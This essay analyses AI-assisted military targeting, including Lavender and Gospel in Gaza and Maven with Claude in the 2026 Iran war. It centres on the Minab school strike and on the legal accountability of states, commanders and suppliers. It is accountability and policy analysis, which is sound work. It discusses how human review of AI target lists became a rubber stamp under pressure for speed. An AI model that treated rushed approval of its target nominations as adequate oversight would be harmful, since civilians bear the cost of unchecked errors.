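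The NTSB can only recommend changes to an aircraft, but the FAA can impose them on a whole fleet. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had the data but did not use all of its power. That crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people. The flight recorder showed that software acting on false sensor readings had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but left the aircraft flying. In March 2019 the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the model until Boeing had changed the software.

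For more than four months, the main remedy for a fault in the machine had been to tell pilots to cope with it.

### When a record changes conduct

A plane crash is hard to miss. Airlines and manufacturers lose money and customers after a crash, so they share the passengers' interest in preventing another. An armed force may not know that it has killed the wrong person, and it has reasons to keep its methods secret from the enemy. According to the 2018 Joint Staff review, outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Even a complete internal log would have recorded those strikes as successes until someone outside objected. An audit trail therefore needs to be linked to evidence from the ground.

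Military investigations are also less independent. A rear admiral on Central Command's staff led the inquiry into the Vincennes, which was operating under that command. In many of the cases that Khan examined, the command that approved a strike also assessed it. An outside body with security clearance could investigate strikes as the NTSB investigates crashes, but someone would need the power to order the changes it recommends, as the FAA can in aviation. Otherwise, the commander who set the pace of target approvals could ignore a recommendation to slow them.

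Aviation and policing also suggest different uses for a record. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will speak openly. Police body cameras are supposed to change behavior through fear of consequences. McNerney and colleagues found that military investigations carry the stigma of a disciplinary process, which may discourage honest accounts. A military could separate safety investigations from discipline by sending the software data and anonymous testimony to safety analysts, and opening a disciplinary case only on evidence gathered separately. It would lose some deterrence but get better information about faults.

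Police cameras are an imperfect comparison for targeting records. An analyst at a desk usually has longer to think than an officer in a struggle, so fear of review could have more effect. But someone the police have hurt can name the place and time and demand the footage, while a family in Mosul can't know which analyst approved a strike or which log to ask for. Strike cells already kept video and chat messages during the war against Islamic State, so a fuller log would add less scrutiny than a camera adds for an officer who was not previously recorded. Targeting software can record automatically, which avoids the problem of officers choosing when to film, unless people move the awkward parts of a decision to a phone call.

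Software strengthens the comparison with aviation in one respect, because every copy of a program shares the same faults, as every 737 shared the rudder valve, whereas two analysts rarely make exactly the same mistake. One good investigation can therefore prevent many errors if the log identifies the software version and the inputs. How many it prevents depends on how quickly it finds the fault. If a translation fault produces a wrong target in one of every 200 nominations, and the force makes 1,000 nominations a day, there will be 35 wrong nominations if the review takes a week and about 600 if it takes four months.

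## Reports from Gaza and Iran on AI-assisted targeting

Journalists have described AI-assisted targeting in unusual detail in the wars in Gaza, from October 2023, and Iran, from February 2026. In both wars, people approved targets before an attack, so they could in principle have caught mistakes. Most of what outsiders know about how they worked comes from unnamed officers and officials. Neither Israel nor the United States has released the logs that could confirm or refute these accounts.

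### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender to rate people. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised the score, as did changing phones or addresses often. Changing address is weak evidence of being a militant, because the war drove most of the population from their homes.

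According to the officers, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. The total changed with the military's definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, the military let officers act on Lavender's list without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for each score. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch an error only if the system had marked a woman, so it would miss one error the officers described, in which a man had acquired a phone that once belonged to a militant.

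The military gave this approval after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. This is an estimate of people wrongly listed, not of deaths, since the military did not attack everyone on the list. The estimate could be too low, because Lavender's trainers reportedly included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

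The Israeli military rejected this account in a reply that The Guardian published in April 2024. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that the database is not a list of people whom forces may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule can require independent examination even if officers spend only 20 seconds on it, and a database that ranks people can work as a target list if officers treat it as one. A log of how long each officer spent and which files they opened would largely settle the matter. In the experiment with a replica targeting system, Israeli personnel were warier of intelligence from a machine than from an analyst, but they weren't under the constant pressure from commanders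 for more targets that Abraham's sources described.

Less is known about how officers checked Gospel's recommendations. The military has said that it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match could mean that the machine is accurate or that people copy its recommendations.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said before the war that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day, half of which they attacked. If his figures are accurate, they support Shereshevsky's argument that AI can increase the number of attacks. However, Kochavi was advertising the system, and he compared a peacetime year with days of war.

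### Errors and accepted deaths in Gaza

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war commanders could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but maintained that its methods were lawful. These limits are more certain than the 20-second approvals because two newsrooms reported similar figures from different sources.

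Many of these strikes hit men in their family homes, often at night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force bombs 1,000 homes, each containing one marked man and five civilians, and that 100 of the marked men are not militants. The strikes kill 5,000 relatives and neighbours and the 100 wrongly marked men, or 5,100 civilians in all. With perfect identification, the force would cancel 100 strikes and spare 600 civilians, about 12% of the total. The other 4,500 would still die beside correctly identified targets. A limit of four expected civilian deaths per strike would have ruled out all 1,000 strikes, although the force might then have attacked the men somewhere else.

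A strike can kill many civilians even when the software locates the target correctly. Frenkel and Odenheimer (2025) reported in The New York Times that Israeli intelligence used an AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The air strike on 31 October 2023 killed him and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians. A better explanation of how the tool had located Biari would have given the Israeli commander more confidence in the strike.

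Explanations could have helped more with the estimates of civilian deaths. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have fled. If 20 people had lived in a building and three-quarters of the neighbourhood seemed to have left, the estimate was five. But a house that had taken in displaced relatives might hold 30. An officer who could see the calculation might have asked for a check of the building.

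The military also gave up the means to learn from these errors. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had checked who died in an assassination. The officers said the military dropped this check for junior militants Lavender had marked, to save time. Without it, nobody could compare predicted deaths with actual ones or find out how often the marked man was not at home, which one source said had happened many times.

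Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza in the first 25 days, more than in any other month of any air campaign it had monitored. It cannot tell which strikes began with Lavender or Gospel, so the figure does not measure the software's effect. By the officers' account, the safeguards were weak at each stage. The military did not require anyone to read an explanation, the officers who could veto a target hardly examined it, and for many strikes the record did not include a count of the dead.

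### Maven and the pace of the war in Iran

In the war with Iran, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and prepare target lists. An early version recognised only 60% of tanks in tests, but those tests took place years before the war and are weak evidence of how the current software performs. They also measured image recognition rather than the preparation of target lists, and a program that recognises every tank in a photograph can still pass on a database entry that wrongly describes a school as a naval building.

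Accounts differ on how much the AI itself proposed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if officers turned most of the suggested points into targets, but the official description would then understate the model's role.

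The pace of the strikes is better documented. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month. Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes in 40 days, an average of 425 a day. These figures do not show how long analysts spent on each target, because many of the sites had been in American databases for years.

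Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions.

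### How a school stayed on a target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

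The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike. The military's own preliminary inquiry pointed to that conclusion within days, and in May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said he didn't think it was the United States.

The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. It was once part of that compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. These details come from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian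 School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article fiercely critical of the administration. It summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, gives the same account of the analyst's note and adds that analysts reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry.

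The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the playground had appeared. If both reports are right, the old pictures may already have shown a school, and a careful look might have been enough to catch the mistake. Newer pictures would have made the mistake easier to see, but someone would still have had to compare them with the database entry.

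Several news organisations have confirmed that the intelligence was out of date. Two sources told Reuters (2026) this in March, and a UN fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. It is less clear what the planners thought they were attacking. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been on the list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The UN mission concluded that the Americans had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

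According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. It rejected the idea that they had hit the school by accident while attacking the base next door, and called their failure to verify the target more than negligence. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. But on either account, a more accurate missile would have made no difference, because the mistake was the choice of building.

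### Warnings, staff and reliance on software

The people who approved the strikes had reason to doubt their data. Three sources told CNN that senior military officials had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, according to Common Dreams' July summary of the report. Commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, according to the CNN article carried by Egypt Independent. The sources linked that decision directly to the attack on the school.

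It isn't clear how specific the warnings were. A warning that much of the Iranian target list is old gives a commander a reason to slow the whole campaign, but it does not single out one building in Minab. A warning that one building now has a playground would be much harder to dismiss. If the system attached the same general warning to hundreds of targets, officers with a day to strike 1,000 would soon learn to click past it.

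Bloomberg found that staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some Central Command personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

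In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human mistake. Bloomberg's later emphasis on reliance on AI is compatible with this, because it concerns why nobody caught the mistake, which people had made years before Maven processed the entry. The staff thought the software was checking the data, while its maker thought that was the military's job. The part about AI is still the least certain, because it rests on one news organisation's unnamed sources. *Bloomberg* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, repeats the finding but adds no independent evidence.

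The cuts to the US civilian-harm programme had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. The cuts could have made checking targets much slower. If we assume that comparing a target's entry with recent imagery and public sources takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which is just over two working days for ten people and about 21 for one. Ten minutes might have been enough for the school, because it had its own website, as Stewart and Ali (2026) mention in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

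The full team might not have been assigned to that task, and its members might have overlooked the school. Commanders who had ignored the other warnings could also have ignored this one. But the check required few resources compared with the operation, and planners could have started it long before the order to attack because the sites were fixed.

A second strike that day hit a sports hall in Lamerd and killed twenty-two people, according to Anzalone. The UN mission attributed it to an American missile that scatters fragments over a wide area, and Rona explains that the choice of weapon was central to the mission's legal finding. Central Command denies attacking the city that day. No public evidence connects AI to this strike. If the mission is right, current imagery alone would not have prevented the harm, because the weapon's effects needed checking as well as the target.

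### The inquiry into the Minab strike

The military's records were good enough for investigators to reach a preliminary finding quickly. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By 11 March, investigators had reportedly traced the coordinates to a Defense Intelligence Agency database.

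Progress then slowed. In the third stage of the assessment, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Military leaders almost always order this review after a strike this serious, CNN's sources said, but they had not done so by early July. Investigators had interviewed the personnel involved, and Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned. One source said the command had "locked down" the investigation.

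A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the Pentagon had intended its separate investigation to replace the third stage because the case needed people from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Independence is a good reason to bring in outside investigators, but it does not explain why commanders who were still attacking Iran could not see the interim lessons. If other entries in the database were equally old, those commanders needed to know at once.

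In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both relayed the story. According to Crust News, the report lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI as causes. The Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December.

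### Which safeguards could have spared the school

Commanders, analysts and software designers had several chances to stop the Minab strike. The public evidence suggests the following.

| Safeguard | Status | Could it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of why the software listed the site | Unknown | Probably not, if it only repeated the old database entry |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Failed, because it never reached the target database | Yes, if the database had displayed it |
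| Warnings that the data was old | Ignored | Yes, if commanders had held back unchecked targets |
| Automatic search for inconsistent intelligence | Absent, or did not work on this entry | Possibly, if officers had acted on the result |
| Veto before launch | Available but not used | Yes |
| Aborting the missiles in flight | Unknown | Only if someone had noticed the school after launch |
| Audit trail after the strike | Worked at first, then few people had access | No, but it could protect people at other sites |

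If the software had displayed its reasons, it might only have repeated the wrong entry, which placed the building in a naval compound. If it had displayed its sources, with the date of the imagery and the analyst's note beside it, the officer would have had a reason to reject the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and a requirement to show the age of every source would make that failure easier to notice.

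A kill-switch would have been of little use after launch. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can receive new instructions in flight, which may last many minutes, but there is no public report that anyone involved noticed the school before the missiles arrived. The useful time to stop the strike was earlier, when commanders received the warnings about their data.

These American commanders had the authority to refuse, unlike the intelligence analyst in Indiana who could only watch a strike on American troops. Their case is a problem for rules that rely mainly on preserving human authority, because the commanders also needed a reason to use it that outweighed the demand for speed. A ban on striking targets whose intelligence is older than a set limit would have discouraged haste in a way that a warning they could bypass did not.

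### What two wars can establish

If the reports from Gaza and Minab are accurate, people approved targets in both wars without doing the checks that their approval implied. That is enough to refute the claim that human approval is sufficient protection against mistakes, but two cases can't show how often this happens. Reporters hear about schools hit by missiles but seldom about those that an analyst or a program removed from a target list. Maven may have prevented other mistakes in Iran that no outsider could count.

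The Minab case also cannot establish whether the strike would have happened without AI. Stewart and Ali recall that American forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, long before such software existed, and killed more than 400 civilians. The Minab compound had been in the database for years and stood beside a real naval base, so planners working by hand might have put it near the top of a much shorter list. A slower campaign would have left more time to heed the warnings, but it might still have hit the same building on the same morning.

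The evidence from the two wars also doesn't support a single conclusion about the safeguards. At Minab, an up-to-date record of the building and a commander willing to wait for it could have saved everyone in the school, whereas many people in Gaza died in strikes that stayed within the permitted number of civilian deaths.

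## Who has been held responsible after civilian deaths

American forces killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. A Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, in 2015 set off an explosion that killed at least 70 people. Official inquiries found mistakes in all three cases, but prosecutors charged nobody. Although no public account attributes these strikes to AI, they show how much liability an armed force faces after a disaster, and therefore how much liability the safeguards could shift.

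### What each form of responsibility requires

| Form | Who can be responsible | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation |
| Individual criminal liability | Whoever ordered or carried out the attack | Usually intent or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish them |
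| Military discipline | Any member of the force | Neglect of duty can be enough |
| Civil claim against a supplier | The company | A defect or negligence, and no legal immunity |

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Claimants must show that the state broke the law, but they don't have to identify a guilty individual. Hitting the wrong building isn't always a breach, because the state can argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Claimants also need a court that can hear their case. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and many national courts give governments immunity for acts of war.

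Criminal liability depends on the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A gunner who sincerely mistakes a hospital for an enemy building lacks that intent, however careless the error. Courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter and requires awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

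Whether the law requires knowledge or only recklessness matters when software selects targets by probability. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets from a list that is 90% accurate, the rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. He can be almost certain that about 100 of them are wrong while believing that each one is probably right. A court that looked at each attack separately would find that he did not know the target was a civilian, but a court that looked at the whole list would find that he knew civilians would die. No court appears to have settled which approach is correct. Under a recklessness standard, the error rate alone would be damaging evidence.

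Command responsibility does not fill the gap, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. An analyst who makes an honest mistake in forty seconds has committed no war crime, so the superior had no crime to prevent or punish, even if the superior set the time limit. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander committed a crime of his own. In the deterrence model, liability saves the most lives when it applies to the people who control pace and staffing, but command responsibility mostly does not cover them.

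Discipline has a lower threshold. American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from simple neglect, and a commander can issue a reprimand without a trial. But the military itself decides whom to punish, and it may be reluctant to investigate its senior officers.

### How the safeguards change each party's position

| | Explanation | Kill-switch | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
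| Operator | Can prove what the operator knew | If unused, can look like fault | Shows care or haste |
| Commander | Makes it harder to deny knowing the risks | Helps to prove control over the attack | Preserves warnings the commander received |
| State | Makes more checks feasible, so skipping them is harder to excuse | Makes more cancellations feasible | Helps to prove or disprove lawfulness |
| Supplier | Can count as a warning about the product | Lets the supplier blame the user | Shows whether the product met its specification |

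In Airwars' fictional strike, an analyst who sees only Christo's score of seven can plausibly claim an honest mistake. If the screen also shows the original text message, and an analyst who understands the dialect approves the target anyway, a prosecutor has evidence of what the analyst knew. A cautious analyst might choose not to open the message, but a full log would record that choice, and a disciplinary board could treat it as neglect.

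Fitting a weapon with a kill-switch expands a force's legal duty to take feasible precautions, because the force can now cancel attacks that it previously could not. An investigator who has the video can later pause it when a child appears and ask why nobody pressed the button, but the operator saw that moment only once, among everything else on the screen.

Logs can be used to clear people as well as convict them, and whom they identify depends largely on where they begin. The lawyer Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, wants each system's logs to contain a "responsibility matrix" that links every stage, from data collection to after-action review, to identifiable people or teams. Such a log would include whoever chose the threshold of seven, whereas one that begins with the approval would name only the analyst. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support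 Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that people wrongly treat these systems as mere aids, when the systems may constrain or exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. If they are right, logs should begin before the approval.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 14 staff, 24 patients and four caretakers. The crew had meant to hit a building about 450 yards away, but the aircraft had flown off course, and equipment and communications failures contributed to the mistake. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew could not access the list in flight, Mother Jones (2016) reported. According to PBS, the gunship fired for 30 minutes before anyone realised the mistake and halted the attack. Investigators concluded that nobody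 involved knew the compound was a hospital, but that commanders on the ground and in the air should have known.

The legal outcome depended on whether the personnel knew what they were striking, rather than on whether they had failed to find out. DW's *US military* (2016) quotes the finding that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon still found no war crime because, as Stars and Stripes (2016) explained, they did not know they were striking a medical facility. MSF called for an independent international investigation, which never took place.

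The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) listed one officer suspended from command, seven letters of reprimand, six referrals to counselling and two orders to retrain. DW reported that all 16 received letters of reprimand, which would be considerably harsher because such letters can end a career. In either case, the penalties extended beyond the gunship's crew. Stars and Stripes reported that a general lost his command and that the military sent five of the 16 out of Afghanistan. These penalties count against the idea that armed forces always blame the most junior person available.

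The United States offered money to more than 170 people and families as gestures of sympathy, at $3,000 for an injury and $6,000 for a death. At that rate, payments for all 42 deaths would total $252,000, which is unlikely to affect how an air force plans its operations. The victims of the USS Vincennes had a government to bring their case, and Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled without admitting liability, paying $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner, or about $249,000 each.

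After the Kabul strike, nobody received even a reprimand. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that the strike had broken no law, and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also disclosed that surveillance video showed a child in the area two minutes before launch, but said viewers could easily have missed the child in real time. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders, neither of whom had proposed any punishment. The Pentagon had offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

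If an armed force calls ten deaths a failure of the system and then excuses everyone who ran it, it needs some other pressure to change. Defenders of this outcome can cite aviation's no-blame inquiries, but aviation also has regulators who can order a repair. They can also cite Hathaway's doubts about prosecuting individuals. The video would have made a case against the strike team look simple, even if Said was right that the child was hard to see.

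### The Dutch record

Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija on the night of 2–3 June 2015. Planners had predicted no civilian deaths, but explosives inside the factory blew up and wrecked parts of the neighbouring residential districts. The main inquiry, by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), found that intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives. It also found that Dutch and American personnel should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, including families who had fled there. The responsible American commander had knowingly taken a risk. The Netherlands had also taken a risk by sending neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser to the Coalition's air operations centre in Qatar.

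Despite these findings about intelligence and staffing, the only person to face an individual inquiry was the Dutch detachment commander, over how he had completed an after-action report. Dutch forces send prosecutors such a report on each use of weapons, and prosecutors must investigate any suspicion of civilian casualties. The commander suspected deaths as soon as he saw the video of the attack and telephoned the ministry within hours, but he did not include the suspicion in the report. The commission thought he should have. Three outside investigators disagreed in December 2025, finding that he had followed the practice of the time, which was to report only what someone had observed.

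Under that practice, just one of more than 500 forms from 2014 to 2016 mentioned suspected civilian casualties, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament. If Dutch strikes harmed civilians as often as Coalition strikes overall (about 1% of the time by official figures, 4.5% by Airwars') and each form covered one strike, between 5 and 23 forms should have mentioned harm. The forms may all have been truthful, but they rarely gave prosecutors a reason to act. Prosecutors eventually investigated Hawija but charged no one. An audit trail for AI would have the same weakness if it had a field for confirmed casualties but none for suspected ones.

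The ministry also told the commission that the air force had overwritten its video from a flight over Hawija the morning after the strike. In March 2025, three days after the newspaper de Volkskrant questioned that claim, the minister announced that the video had turned up at an air base. It had been in the archive throughout. A separate inquiry blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, and found no sign that anyone had hidden it.

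The Dutch government has apologised for Hawija but maintains that the strike was lawful, which in its view makes the Netherlands responsible for the consequences but not liable for them. According to a second letter from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, in May 2026, the ministry has offered the community almost €4.5 million in completed projects and about €10 million more to come, but has offered individuals nothing. In June parliament asked the government to explore limited payments to victims with well-documented cases. A ministry memo of 13 July advised the minister to decline, mainly on the ground that the strike was lawful. It added that paying only people with good documents would be unfair to the others.

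Survivors have sued the Dutch government, which told the court that it had expected very little collateral damage but could not produce supporting evidence, such as the targeting file, because the United States held most of it as classified information. The court then ruled in an interim judgment that a state claiming to have acted lawfully must provide information to support the claim, according to *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The court assigned other judges to decide whether the government had valid reasons for withholding the material. The case was still pending in July 2026.

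The Netherlands has already lost one case of this kind, over the shelling of a residential compound in Afghanistan's Chora valley in 2007. The government argued that the Taliban were using the houses, but a court in The Hague ruled the attack unlawful because the state had not sufficiently explained how it reached that conclusion (Al Arabiya, 2022). According to Courthouse News, the defence ministry estimated that 50 to 80 of the dead at Chora were civilians but disputed how many its own forces had killed. The state did not appeal and agreed to pay damages (Just Security discusses the ruling in *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*).

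The Chora case suggests that a log's value to a state depends on who bears the burden of proof. If victims must prove that a strike was unlawful, a government is safest with no records, or with records that only an ally can release. A government that must justify the strike has a reason to keep a full record, because that record is its best defence. A country that fights with American targeting software may face the Hawija problem again, since the Pentagon or its supplier could own the logs.

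In March 2026 the Dutch ministry admitted killing seven civilians in a 2016 strike on a university building in Mosul, apologised, and offered compensation to their relatives. Investigators had visited the site and interviewed witnesses. US Central Command still classes the report of these deaths as "non-credible". Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the intelligence behind the strike was seven weeks old, which was within the limit the Coalition allowed. An age limit on intelligence is one of the measures that might have saved the school in Minab, but it is only useful if the limit is short.

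### Protection for suppliers and the state in US courts

A family from Kabul or Minab would have little chance of suing the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for wrongs by federal employees, but excludes those "arising out of the combatant activities" of the military in wartime. It also excludes claims over discretionary policy decisions and events in foreign countries.

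These exceptions do not cover contractors, but judges have created a separate defence for them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

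Suppose the Pentagon orders a profiling system with a threshold of seven, and the company delivers it with a written warning that one in ten people above the threshold will be civilians. The company has a good chance of meeting all three conditions. Explainability rules require this kind of information, and the warning protects the company whether or not anyone in the targeting cell reads it. The defence is much weaker for a stock product, or for a fault that the government's specifications did not cover.

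In April 2026, the US Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. An injured American soldier had sued Fluor, whose subcontractor employed a Taliban operative at Bagram air base. The man built a bomb there, partly with tools he didn't need for his job, and killed five people. Army investigators called Fluor's lax supervision the main contributing factor. Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combatant activities. The justices let it proceed by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct in question. They have not found Fluor liable. Bloomberg Law expects contractors to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept (*Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026).

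Under this reasoning, state law is set aside only where the conduct can fairly count as the military's own. A log could therefore decide a case against an AI company. If it shows that the software exceeded a limit in the contract, the company is exposed to liability. If it shows that an officer reviewed the output and approved the target, the company can argue that the military made the decision, and the military has immunity for decisions in combat. Most of the Senate bills treat human approval as the main protection for civilians, but it could mean that nobody can be sued for a software error. The argument is untested for targeting software. Foreign civilians would also face obstacles that the soldier did not, including military secrecy and disputes over which country's law applies.

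Suppliers can also commit crimes, but prosecutors have to prove what they knew. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. In a civil case, an appeals court in The Hague held in September 2026 that another Dutch company was not liable for allegedly supplying raw materials for the same weapon, according to Drimble's *Hof* (2026). An AI company that receives usage logs from a targeting cell would find it harder to deny knowing how its customer uses the product, so it has a reason to prefer not to receive them.

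### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can also divide responsibility between a supplier and a state. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute.

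Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal bases, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026; Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

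The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Armed forces answer to an elected government, while a company that can forbid a lawful use has power over operations without having to answer for the result. Commanders also can't make plans that depend on a tool its maker may withdraw. But the maker often knows the model's faults best, and banning the uses for which it is least reliable works like a kill-switch that acts before deployment. Without the power to impose such a ban, the company can only warn the military about those faults.

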